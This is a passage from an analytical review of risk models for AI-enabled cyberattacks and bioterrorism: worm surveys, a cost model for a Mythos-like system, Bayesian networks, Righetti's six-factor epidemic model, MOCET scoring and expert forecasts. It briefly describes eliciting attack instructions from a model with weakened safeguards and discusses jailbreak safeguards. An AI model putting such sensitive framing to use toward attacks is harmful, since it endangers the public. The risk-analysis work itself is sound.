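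Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people to a survey, choosing experts who were easy to reach, and paid participants about $700 each on average. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. In a second wave, in December and January, 13 superforecasters answered again but only four experts did, so the expert median in that wave is the midpoint between the middle two answers. Participants read a 16-page briefing from which Halstead and Righetti had removed their own probabilities to avoid influencing the answers.

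The AI scenario roughly tripled the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. It also raised the median expected damage from all such worms two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

Halstead and Righetti also calculated the risk from its parts. For each of five classes of attacker, based on RAND's scale, they multiply the probability that the class could launch a worm by the probability that at least one member would want to. If pᵢ is the result for class i, then

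P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₅)

Multiplying the probability of at least one attack in a year by the damage per attack gives the expected damage from the year's first attack. By this method, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage, though the intervals around the estimates are wide. Later attacks are left out because the first might prompt better defenses or inspire imitators, and there was no good way to model either effect.

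This model has far fewer parameters than SaferAI's attack chains. Halstead and Righetti defend this by arguing that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse. The model has no separate term for the number of attackers in each class, which they now think was probably a mistake. They also supplied the damage figure themselves instead of asking the participants. The direct estimates and the model agree on the rough size of the risk, but this is weak confirmation because many of the same people supplied both sets of answers. The model also leaves out worms that change their own code after release. Fortune (2026) has reported on an AI-driven worm that uses a freely downloadable language model to look for new flaws as it spreads.

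The experts' and superforecasters' medians were of the same order of magnitude, but individual answers differed much more, especially on how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that safeguards or a four-month head start for defenders would reduce the risk, but estimates of how much varied widely.

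The median superforecaster expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2029, and the median expert expected it in 2031. Within months of the survey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better than earlier models at developing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative and find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would already meet the scenario's condition.

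Past worms provide a rough check on the baseline. Halstead and Righetti's chart of major worms covers the 26 years from 1998 to 2023. If NotPetya was the only one to cause about $10 billion in damage, as their estimates suggest, the annual probability is about 4%, with a 90% interval from 0.2% to 17%. (Some older estimates put other worms in the same range, but Halstead and Righetti consider many of these unreliable.) Even the bottom of that interval is 20 times the limit of one in ten thousand, so if the past is a fair guide, the risk of a harm this size is above the limit. The past may not be a fair guide, because both 2017 worms used exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

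The effect of AI is harder to estimate. The upper end of the interval for the historical rate is about 85 times the lower end, so a tripling of the risk would be small compared with the uncertainty in that rate.

### From a baseline to a safety threshold

Anterola and colleagues calculated that a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to selected users in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, or about 14%, to the $500 billion baseline if it were open to the public.

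This calculation uses very little data. The baseline comes from Lukosiute and colleagues, and the evidence of the model's capability comes from a test range, where the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues chose the other values themselves and describe them as illustrative. They divide the baseline among ten types of attack and, for each, pick the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success so that the products add up to $500 billion. For password phishing, for example, they assume 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $80 billion. They also chose how much AI raises the number of attempts and the success rates.

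About 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill crime such as phishing and common malware. Defenders use AI against these crimes, but the central calculation leaves this out. Anterola and colleagues tested several values for the effect of defenders' AI use. The last three rows of the table rely on their statement that all the dollar figures scale in proportion to the baseline.

| Change to the calculation | Added harm per year |
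|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Defensive AI cancels half of the added low-skill harm | $43.1 billion |
| Defensive AI cancels all of the added low-skill harm | $18.3 billion |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $136 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion, and defensive AI cancels all of the added low-skill harm | $3.7 billion |

Varying just two inputs can change the result by a factor of 37, and Anterola and colleagues did not run a simulation to combine the uncertainty in all the inputs. Their only strong claim is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. This holds in every row, but mainly because $1 billion is only 0.2% of a $500 billion baseline and 1% of a $100 billion one, so almost any noticeable effect of AI on crime would exceed it.

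The calculation is much less helpful for deciding whether restricted access would be safe enough. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the restrictions would have to reduce it to about 1.5% of what public access would cause, or 0.7% with a baseline of $1 trillion and 7% with a baseline of $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements of what identity checks and monitoring achieve, so they assigned their own values here too. With those values, the added harm from giving access only to vetted users stays below $1 billion for the central baseline but comes within a factor of two of that limit near the top of the range. They propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all, which sensibly avoids relying on the dollar figures.

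### Why there is no biological equivalent

Anterola and colleagues set up the same formula for biological attacks but did not fill in the numbers. The yearly number of sophisticated attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often an attempt succeeds at every stage, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates with intervals, but there are no outcomes to test them against, whereas later data can show that a cybercrime estimate was wrong.

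They also lacked a suitable test of AI capability. They wanted one that AI systems had not already mastered, that several organizations had validated and that covered an attack from beginning to end. No biological test meets all three conditions. Anthropic's trials with human experts come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders can't replicate them. One model in these trials raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and a later one by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. These differences may be noise because the samples were small and the results had no uncertainty intervals.

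Anterola and colleagues instead describe a future threshold, which would apply when a simulation showed AI raising the overall chance of success by more than a fixed factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile. The increase would have to come mainly from the stages that depend on materials and hands-on skill, because they reason that help with information makes little difference while those stages remain very difficult.

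Because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the overall risk, even if the other factors are so small that the absolute increase is slight. An attempt whose chance of success rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 will still almost certainly fail, but the increase could decide whether the risk stays within a limit as low as 1 in 10,000.

### Networks instead of chains

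Multiplying steps is not the only way to structure a model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks. Such a network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The probability of any complete set of values is

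P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

where the "parents" of a variable are those with arrows leading to it. The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, favors this approach because it can combine different kinds of evidence and update the result as new evidence arrives.

The phishing case study covers how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of targets, the automation of attacks and the number of messages sent, as well as the defenses against them. It turns these observations into measurable variables. The case illustrates the method and does not propose a definitive threshold.

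A network can account for a common cause that affects more than one step of an attack. In an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI-written messages are good enough to deceive both spam filters and readers. If they are, 40% get past the filter and 20% of those fool the reader, so 8% succeed. If they aren't, the figures are 4% and 2%, so 0.08% succeed. The overall success rate is the average of the two, about 4.0%. A simple chain that multiplied the average rates for the two steps, 22% and 11%, would give only 2.4%, because it would ignore that message quality affects both steps.

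In the network, evidence about one step also changes the estimate for the other. If a test message gets past the filter, the probability that AI messages are good enough rises from 50% to 91%, and the expected chance of fooling a reader rises from 11% to 18%.

This flexibility requires more numbers. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 probabilities, and experts have to guess them where data are lacking. A network can represent only the shared causes its builders thought to include.

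Researchers from both camps, including Jackson and Raman from Berkeley and Murray and Papadatos from SaferAI, compared the two approaches in the September 2026 paper that followed the 22-expert workshop. Jackson and colleagues list model structure and validation among the open questions. They call for independent evaluation, tiered disclosure and institutions to maintain and update risk models.

The two questions are connected because choosing between structures requires comparing them with outcomes. In the invented example, about a thousand test messages would distinguish a success rate of 2.4% from one of 4.0%. Nobody can collect a sample that large for a type of attack that happens once in several decades.

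## Models that break the risk of bioterrorism into factors

Anterola and colleagues left the biological version of their formula blank because nobody has observed the attempts, successes or deaths needed to fill it in. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) fills in a similar formula for one scenario, in which a lone attacker deliberately starts an epidemic. Luca Righetti of GovAI also co-authored the study of computer worms.

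In this model, a "lone" attacker is one to five people who take no direction from a state or terrorist organization, and an epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out states, larger groups and biological agents that don't spread between people, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk. He chose lone attackers partly because they are the least capable today, so AI could increase their capabilities the most.

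### Six factors

Righetti estimates

Expected annual deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

Here A is the number of people with the education and money to try, and L is the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory. O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as the need to avoid the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. The first five factors together give the annual probability of an epidemic.

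He estimates the first four factors separately for three groups and adds up the results. The table gives his central values, with the interval ratio in brackets.

| Factor | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | People with a science or engineering degree | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the means | 150,000 (10) | 20 million (4) | 200 million (4) |
| L: laboratory success | 20% (10) | 1% (40) | 0.05% (40) |
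| O: operational success | 65% (2.5) | 26% (7) | 26% (7) |
| R: attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (100) | 0.03 (100) | 0.01 (100) |
| E: release becomes an epidemic | 20% (4) | 20% (4) | 20% (4) |
| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (100) | 2.5 million (100) | 2.5 million (100) |

The evidence is best for the first and last factors in the formula, A and D. Righetti estimated A by scaling up US statistics on degrees and household wealth to the whole world. He estimated D from the record of natural pandemics, where the average number of deaths depends heavily on the worst ones. Most of the estimates he compared put the average at 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers it to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

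The chance of success in the laboratory is more contentious. Righetti found no public study that had measured how well novices do. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a trained biologist would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could manage with online help. As a check, he borrowed error rates from other fields and applied them to a procedure with 14 difficult steps. If the chance of a mistake at each step is 3%, as one study found for surgery, 65% of attempts would succeed. If it is 16%, the rate a standard engineering method uses for complex tasks, only 9% would succeed.

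L also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey that about half of would-be attackers give up whenever the required time doubles, so only 8% of those who put in a month would continue for a year. The survey's median answers imply that most of the science graduates who succeed today would need at least a year. An AI system would therefore have to help people succeed within three to six months to have a large effect.

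For operational success, Righetti looked at how often past terrorists acquired the weapons they wanted, how often they gave themselves away and how often their attacks killed anyone. These rates suggest a success rate of about 20% for novices in general. He then raised the figure because people who have already succeeded in the laboratory are probably more capable and determined than most novices. He made this adjustment instead of formally modelling a correlation between L and O. One reviewer could not separate the two factors, calling them "too intertwined".

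### Estimating how many people would try

Righetti expects the number of people who would try to be the hardest factor to narrow down. From 30 years of known cases, he judged that about two people with science degrees might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, a rate of roughly 0.01 per million people per year. Another of his comparisons, attempts to assassinate US presidents, gives about 0.1 per million. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave answers as high as 100 per million, and he suspected that they had misread the question.

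Counting past cases can't settle this, because a rate based on two events has an interval ratio of about 18 from chance alone, even if Righetti classified both cases correctly. Public records also miss plots that failed early or that the police kept quiet. For ricin, a poison that criminals have used, they show about eight incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use it, which is more than 30 times the recorded rate of incidents.

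He also warns that, without long observation, it is hard to tell a rate of once in a hundred years from once in a thousand or ten thousand. This is a serious problem for any model that must estimate a rate of one in ten thousand, as this one does for one of its factors.

The interval for E looks too narrow. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it spreads to get 16%, which he rounds to 20%, with an interval from 10% to 40%. But survey answers on whether a suitable virus exists formed two clusters, one low and one high, and an interval in the middle falls between them without representing either. Because of this split, Righetti gave the survey little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts. He published few details because the subject is sensitive, so outsiders can't check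 his estimate of E, which has the second-smallest interval ratio in the biologists' column.

### How AI changes the factors

Righetti defines capability thresholds by the results of tests. An AI system is a "lab coach" if, in a randomized trial, it enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It is an "ops coach" if graduates using it can write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores 7 out of 9. (In a 2023 study by RAND, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.)

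If a system crosses both thresholds, L for science graduates rises from 1% to 11%. Righetti leaves O unchanged, reasoning that better planning would roughly offset the lower average ability of the people who now get that far. He also doubles L for biologists and raises it to 1% for the third group. He doubles R for everyone except the biologists, because more people might try if success seemed more likely.

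Working through these changes one at a time, with the rounded values, shows how much depends on the last two.

| Change | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| More science graduates succeed in the laboratory | 0.47% |
| More biologists and others succeed too | 0.68% |
| More people try | 1.1% |

The trial that defines the lab coach would measure only the first change. Nearly half of the total increase comes from the assumption that more people would try, and one reviewer left that factor unchanged because raising it seemed too speculative.

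The interaction between ability and willingness can be much larger than this. Righetti found that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

AI also changes who the likely attackers are. Biologists with PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk in the baseline and about a fifth once both thresholds are crossed.

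### Medians and averages

The table lists Righetti's results alongside those of his 11 reviewers, who were six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters.

| Estimate | Median | 90% interval | Interval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, baseline (Righetti) | 0.15% | 0.02–1.4% | 70 |
| Annual probability, baseline (reviewers) | 0.1% | 0.01–1% | 100 |
| Annual probability, both thresholds crossed (Righetti) | 1.0% | 0.15–13% | 87 |
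| Annual probability, both thresholds crossed (reviewers) | 0.6% | 0.1–3.3% | 33 |
| Expected annual deaths, baseline (Righetti) | 2,000 | 146–35,000 | 240 |
| Expected annual deaths, baseline (reviewers) | 2,000 | 100–68,000 | 680 |
| Expected annual deaths, both thresholds crossed (Righetti) | 14,000 | 1,200–305,000 | 254 |
| Expected annual deaths, both thresholds crossed (reviewers) | 8,000 | 550–250,000 | 455 |

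(GovAI's web page about the study gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own estimates, which match the reviewers' medians instead of the figures in his report.)

The central values of the first five factors reproduce his baseline probability of 0.15%. But multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 a year, almost twice the published 2,000. This is probably because the 2.5 million in the table is close to an average, while the published 2,000 is a median over the simulation runs. The appendix gives D a lognormal distribution, and a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million has an average of about 2.7 million and a median of 1 million. Multiplying 0.15% by that median gives 1,500 a year, which is closer to 2,000.

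Righetti reports that AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion using the US government's valuation of a life. The 12,000 figure is the difference between two medians, but expected annual harm is an average. If the published intervals are roughly lognormal, the averages are about four times the medians, or 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it, so the increase would be about 50,000.

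The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read his draft, including his estimates, before giving their own. He accepts that this may have anchored them. The group's interval also leaves out much of the reviewers' disagreement, because Righetti took the median of their 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles, whereas Murray and colleagues combined whole distributions. For several factors, some reviewers' intervals didn't overlap. Among the six experts alone, the interval for baseline deaths runs from 58 to 237,000, a ratio of about 4,100.

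### Why products of uncertain factors spread

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the factors are independent, the variances of those logarithms add up. A lognormal factor's 90% interval is always 3.29 standard deviations wide on a log scale, so the squares of the widths add up too. For factors with interval ratios r₁ to rₙ, the ratio r of the product follows from

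(log r)² = (log r₁)² + (log r₂)² + … + (log rₙ)²

Suppose a model multiplies six factors, each with an interval ratio of 10. On a base-10 log scale, each interval has a width of 1. The squares of the widths add up to 6, so the product's interval has a width of √6, or about 2.45. That is a ratio of 10^2.45, or about 280, compared with a million if all six errors were in the same direction.

Learning one of these six factors exactly would only reduce the product's ratio from 280 to about 170. Narrowing all six from a ratio of 10 to a ratio of 3 would reduce it to about 15.

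When the errors are correlated, each pair of factors adds another term, 2ρ × log rᵢ × log rⱼ, where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two factors.

| Correlation between every pair of the six factors | Interval ratio of the product |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 54 |
| 0 | 280 |
| 0.2 | 2,900 |
| 0.5 | 38,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |

Even a weak positive correlation between the errors in the factors makes their product much less precise, because six factors form 15 pairs and each correlated pair adds uncertainty. A negative correlation makes the product more precise. Errors could be negatively correlated if an analyst who overestimates how many people could make a virus tends to underestimate how many of them would want to.

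The rule works well on Righetti's numbers. For biologists, the ratios of the first four factors are 10, 10, 2.5 and 100, so the rule gives a ratio of 303 for the chance of an attack. His simulation gave an interval from 0.02% to 6%, a ratio of 300.

Adding E raises the ratio for this group to about 360. A perfect measurement of laboratory success would reduce it only to about 220, while perfect knowledge of how many biologists would try would reduce it to about 39. The difference is large because the calculation squares each factor's uncertainty, so the widest factor contributes most of the total. Laboratory trials can improve the estimate of L but provide very little information about R, and Righetti thinks that only governments with secret intelligence have much chance of narrowing R.

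If L and R were perfectly correlated, the ratio would rise from 360 to about 1,750. Some correlation is likely, because if making a virus is easier than Righetti believes, more people will probably try.

### What the model can resolve

Righetti's baseline median is 15 times the limit of one in ten thousand, and the bottom of his interval is twice the limit. On these numbers, the true risk has about a 98% probability of exceeding the limit. Even an imprecise model can support this conclusion, because the estimate is so far above the limit.

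However, the result depends on the assumption that errors in the estimates for the three groups are independent. The ratio is 300 for attacks by biologists and, by the rule above, about 580 for each of the other groups, yet the published interval for all three together runs from 0.1% to 8%, a ratio of only 80. This is almost exactly what independent errors would give, because a low estimate for one group usually comes with a higher one for another.

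But the errors can hardly be independent, because the same person estimated R for all three groups from much the same evidence. If the three groups' errors always ran in the same direction, the interval for an epidemic would run from about 0.005% to 2%, and the probability that the risk exceeds one in ten thousand would fall from 98% to about 90%. The reviewers' interval already starts at the limit. The annual risk of a lone-attacker epidemic therefore probably exceeds one in ten thousand, but this is less certain than the published interval suggests.

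Larger epidemics are a harder test, but Righetti's range for D allows a rough calculation if it describes how outbreaks differ from each other. He calls D average severity in his appendix but takes the range from the sizes of individual outbreaks. The last column adds his third threshold, "virus discovery", at which AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses. There he raises E to 30% and the top of the interval for D to 100 million deaths.

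| Deaths | Baseline | Lab and ops coach | With virus discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 1.3% (0.17–15%) |
| More than 10 million | 0.008% (0.001–0.07%) | 0.05% (0.008–0.6%) | 0.4% (0.05–4%) |
| More than 100 million | 0.00008% (0.00001–0.0007%) | 0.0005% (0.00008–0.006%) | 0.07% (0.009–0.7%) |

For an epidemic that kills more than 10 million people, the baseline is close to 0.01%. The interval runs from a tenth of the limit to seven times the limit, so the risk could be above or below it. With the lab and ops coach, the median rises to five times the limit, but the interval still includes the limit.

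For epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, whether the risk is below the limit depends on the assumed distribution of deaths. The lognormal distribution implies that 1 in 2,000 lone-attacker epidemics would be that large, so the risk with the lab and ops coach looks safely below the limit. But if, beyond 10 million deaths, the chance of exceeding a given toll is inversely proportional to the toll, 1 in 200 would be that large. The interval for the risk would then run from 0.0008% to 0.06%, which includes the limit.

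### Scoring an AI system's instructions

Some models start from the text an AI system produces instead of from a population of attackers. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) divides an attack into five steps and takes their probabilities from an OpenAI experiment. In that experiment, 100 participants wrote answers to questions about each stage of an attack, half with a chatbot and half with only the internet, and experts scored the accuracy of the answers out of 10. Walsh treats the scores as probabilities of success, multiplies them in 10,000 simulation runs and assumes 100,000 deaths per successful attack. The expected toll is 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

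Walsh rightly calls the scenario theoretical. A score of 3.5 out of 10 at every step produces the lower result, and a score of 4.4 produces the higher one. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, but multiplying five small differences gives a more than threefold increase in deaths. Someone who writes a good answer about a step may also fail to carry it out in a laboratory. Walsh notes that probability and harm aren't independent, because a more severe disease may be harder to obtain and may provoke a stronger public health response.

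Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, automated the scoring. They asked a small, freely available language model with weakened safeguards for instructions, divided its answers into steps, and had a program estimate the chance that each step was right. The program looked up the 20 most similar items in a stored set, such as benchmark questions, and used the success rate on those. The MOCET score is

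MOCET = P(every step succeeds) × W

where W is the average number of people killed or injured in past attacks with the same agent. Multiplying the score by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, gives a "cumulative" score per year.

| Agent | P, from the program | P, from two human raters | MOCET score | Cumulative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 1.18% | 16.5% | 0.58 | 17.5 |
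| Sarin (a chemical agent) | 0.82% | 0.5% | 18.9 | 568 |

For anthrax, the human raters' probability was 14 times the program's, and using the raters' figure would raise the cumulative score from 17.5 to about 245. Kim and Potluri see this comparison as indirect support for their method, but a 14-fold error in one of two cases is a poor result for a score they describe as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

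The cumulative score is even less credible because it assumes that every mass murderer in the country would choose the agent being scored and follow the AI system's instructions. For sarin, this implies about one successful attack every four years in the United States alone, but Kim and Potluri list only five major sarin attacks worldwide since 1975.

The paper describes its method as robust because a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the result by only about 1%. Its proof covers a narrower case, in which the steps' probabilities differ from one another by about 10% and the analyst replaces each with their average. If the average itself is wrong by 10%, the errors no longer cancel, and across 20 steps the result would be wrong by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or almost 7.

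MOCET measures how accurate a system's instructions are, weighted by the harm that similar weapons have caused. This might help a developer compare two versions of the same system. MOCET can't provide an annual probability because it includes no estimate of who would attempt an attack, whether they could carry out correct instructions, or whether anyone would stop them.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these models assign probabilities to attackers' behavior, as an engineer might to the failure of a valve, but attackers can study the defenses and look for a way around them. A committee of the US National Academies made this objection in 2008, when it reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk. The department had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use. The committee argued that these choices depend on what defenders do,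 and recommended modeling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who pick the option that serves them best.

The difference matters most for judging safeguards. In an invented example, attackers can choose between two routes, with a 4% chance of success on the first and 3% on the second, and 90% have chosen the first in the past. The average chance of success is 3.9%. A safeguard then closes the first route. A model that assumes attackers' choices stay fixed puts the remaining risk at 0.3%, a reduction of more than 90%. If the attackers all switch to the second route, the remaining risk is 3%, a reduction of less than a quarter.

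One reply is that these probabilities express the analyst's uncertainty, so the analyst can revise them when circumstances change. Righetti does this when he doubles R for an AI system that makes success easier. But he chose the factor of two by judgment, and he suggests that future work could link R to L formally.

Another reply is that analysts who replaced fixed probabilities with a game-theoretic model, which works out each side's best move given the other's, would still have to guess what attackers want, what they know and what they can afford. Such a model also assumes that attackers choose well, but much of the research Righetti reviewed describes lone terrorists as careless and not very strategic. The perfectly adaptive attacker is probably best treated as a worst case. Barry Ezell and colleagues examined the dispute in 2010 and thought no single method was likely to be enough.

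The objection is weaker for the baseline than for the AI scenarios. Past rates reflect attackers' choices under past conditions, so they are a reasonable starting point while those conditions last. They are much weaker evidence of what attackers would do with a new tool. Attackers' willingness can also change quickly without new technology. Righetti cites figures showing that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. His interval for R easily covers a threefold rise like that, but only because its upper bound is 100 times its lower bound.

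## Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and AI systems

Righetti's model needs a separate estimate for each of six factors. Asking people directly for the final probability is faster, and lets them account for paths to harm that a model would leave out. But when two forecasters give only a final probability, readers can't tell which step they disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has run most of the surveys of this kind on AI.

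### Expert forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The 0.3% baseline for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths comes from the institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Twenty-seven of the study's 46 experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. After giving the baseline, the experts considered 13 scenarios in which AI systems had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026. The generalist forecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

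| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but AI safeguards and DNA screening are in place | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus would be a far bigger change than a high score on a test, yet its median risk is slightly lower. Some experts may have taken the test score as a sign of much broader abilities, or the difference may be noise. Either way, the conditional estimates are too rough to rank the scenarios.

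The safeguards in the last row are measures against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought these safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. The experts were judging hypothetical measures, so their estimate provides little evidence of how well any existing safeguard works.

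Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5% for 2028. Yet the institute surveyed another group later that year, and the median was 0.3% again, for a slightly broader definition of harm. Differences between the two groups may explain part of the discrepancy. It is also possible that people who don't expect AI to pass a test until the 2030s will treat an early pass as a sign of very rapid progress, while people who have already seen AI pass it may conclude that the test was less important than it seemed.

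### The precision of a median

The 2025 study's chart of these estimates shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval describes how much the median might change if the institute had recruited a different sample of similar experts, though it is easy to mistake for the range of expert opinion. If the 46 answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the interval runs from about the 17th to the 30th, so the 16 lowest answers could be a thousand times lower without affecting it. Surveying four times as many experts would roughly halve the share of answers the interval covers, but the experts would disagree as much as before.

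The same problem came up with the institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader said the intervals for the risk of human extinction by 2100 seemed narrow, because the upper bounds were only two to five times the lower bounds. Another explained that the intervals were for the median forecast and did not reflect each forecaster's own uncertainty.

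The later survey better shows how much forecasters disagree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the chance that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

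At least a quarter of the forecasters therefore put the risk at or below half the limit of one in ten thousand, and at least a quarter put it at or above 100 times the limit. The top of this range is about three times the median and the bottom is one-sixtieth of the median, so the forecasters disagreed mostly about how small the risk is.

### Predicting the result of a laboratory trial

The same 77 people also predicted the results of a randomized trial, which could be checked within months, unlike forecasts for 2028. The nonprofit Active Site was running the trial, in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. The table gives the median predictions for the share who would complete all three.

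| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster overestimated the success rate with AI about fivefold. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the two groups of novices.

The virologists know the work best, but their predictions were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their routine tasks are for a beginner. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates. But a risk model also needs the uplift, and the comparison is less clear there. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of only a third. Parry and colleagues add that none of the differences between the groups of forecasters was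 statistically significant, although the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of random resamples of the data.

The institute's first panel underestimated how quickly AI would do well on a virology test, and its second panel overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. Better forecasts of test scores would probably not have prevented the second error and might have made it worse.

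Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers spanned a much narrower range. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that information builds consensus. However, the participants had also seen each other's forecasts, so it's impossible to tell how much of the convergence came from the trial and how much from conforming to the group.

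A small change in the median makes sense if the forecasters thought that most of the risk came from people other than novices. Their answers to hypothetical questions suggest they did. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. A simple calculation comes close to both numbers. Suppose novices account for a third of the baseline risk, and the risk from them rises in proportion to their success rate. A fivefold increase then gives

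0.3% × (2/3 + 5 × 1/3) = 0.7%

and a tenfold increase gives 1.2%. In Righetti's baseline, people without a laboratory PhD in biology account for about a quarter of the risk from lone attackers. The forecasters were also considering states, larger groups and accidents, which should make the novices' share smaller. They therefore seem to give novices somewhat more weight than Righetti does.

### Whether accurate forecasters agree about rare events

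One way to choose between conflicting forecasts is to trust the people who have been right before. Parry and colleagues ranked the forecasters by their accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median for the outbreak risk was 0.18%, lower than the full group's, and fell to 0.10% after the result. But selecting for accuracy about the trial did little to settle the size of the risk, since the middle half of the top 15's original answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range that starts at the limit of one in ten thousand.

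The XPT is even less helpful. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's review of the XPT questions that have since resolved, found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Combining forecasts improved accuracy, as it usually does. The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but no more accurate than simply extending past trends. Simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and forecasts of 1% and 0.001% would both look accurate on such questions.

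*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate, with rewards for good arguments, barely moved specialists and superforecasters toward each other. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their estimates partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

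The institute then brought together 22 people with especially different views on AI. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the result in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The worried group put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.1%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. Learning the answer to the best question would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

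### Changing the format of the question

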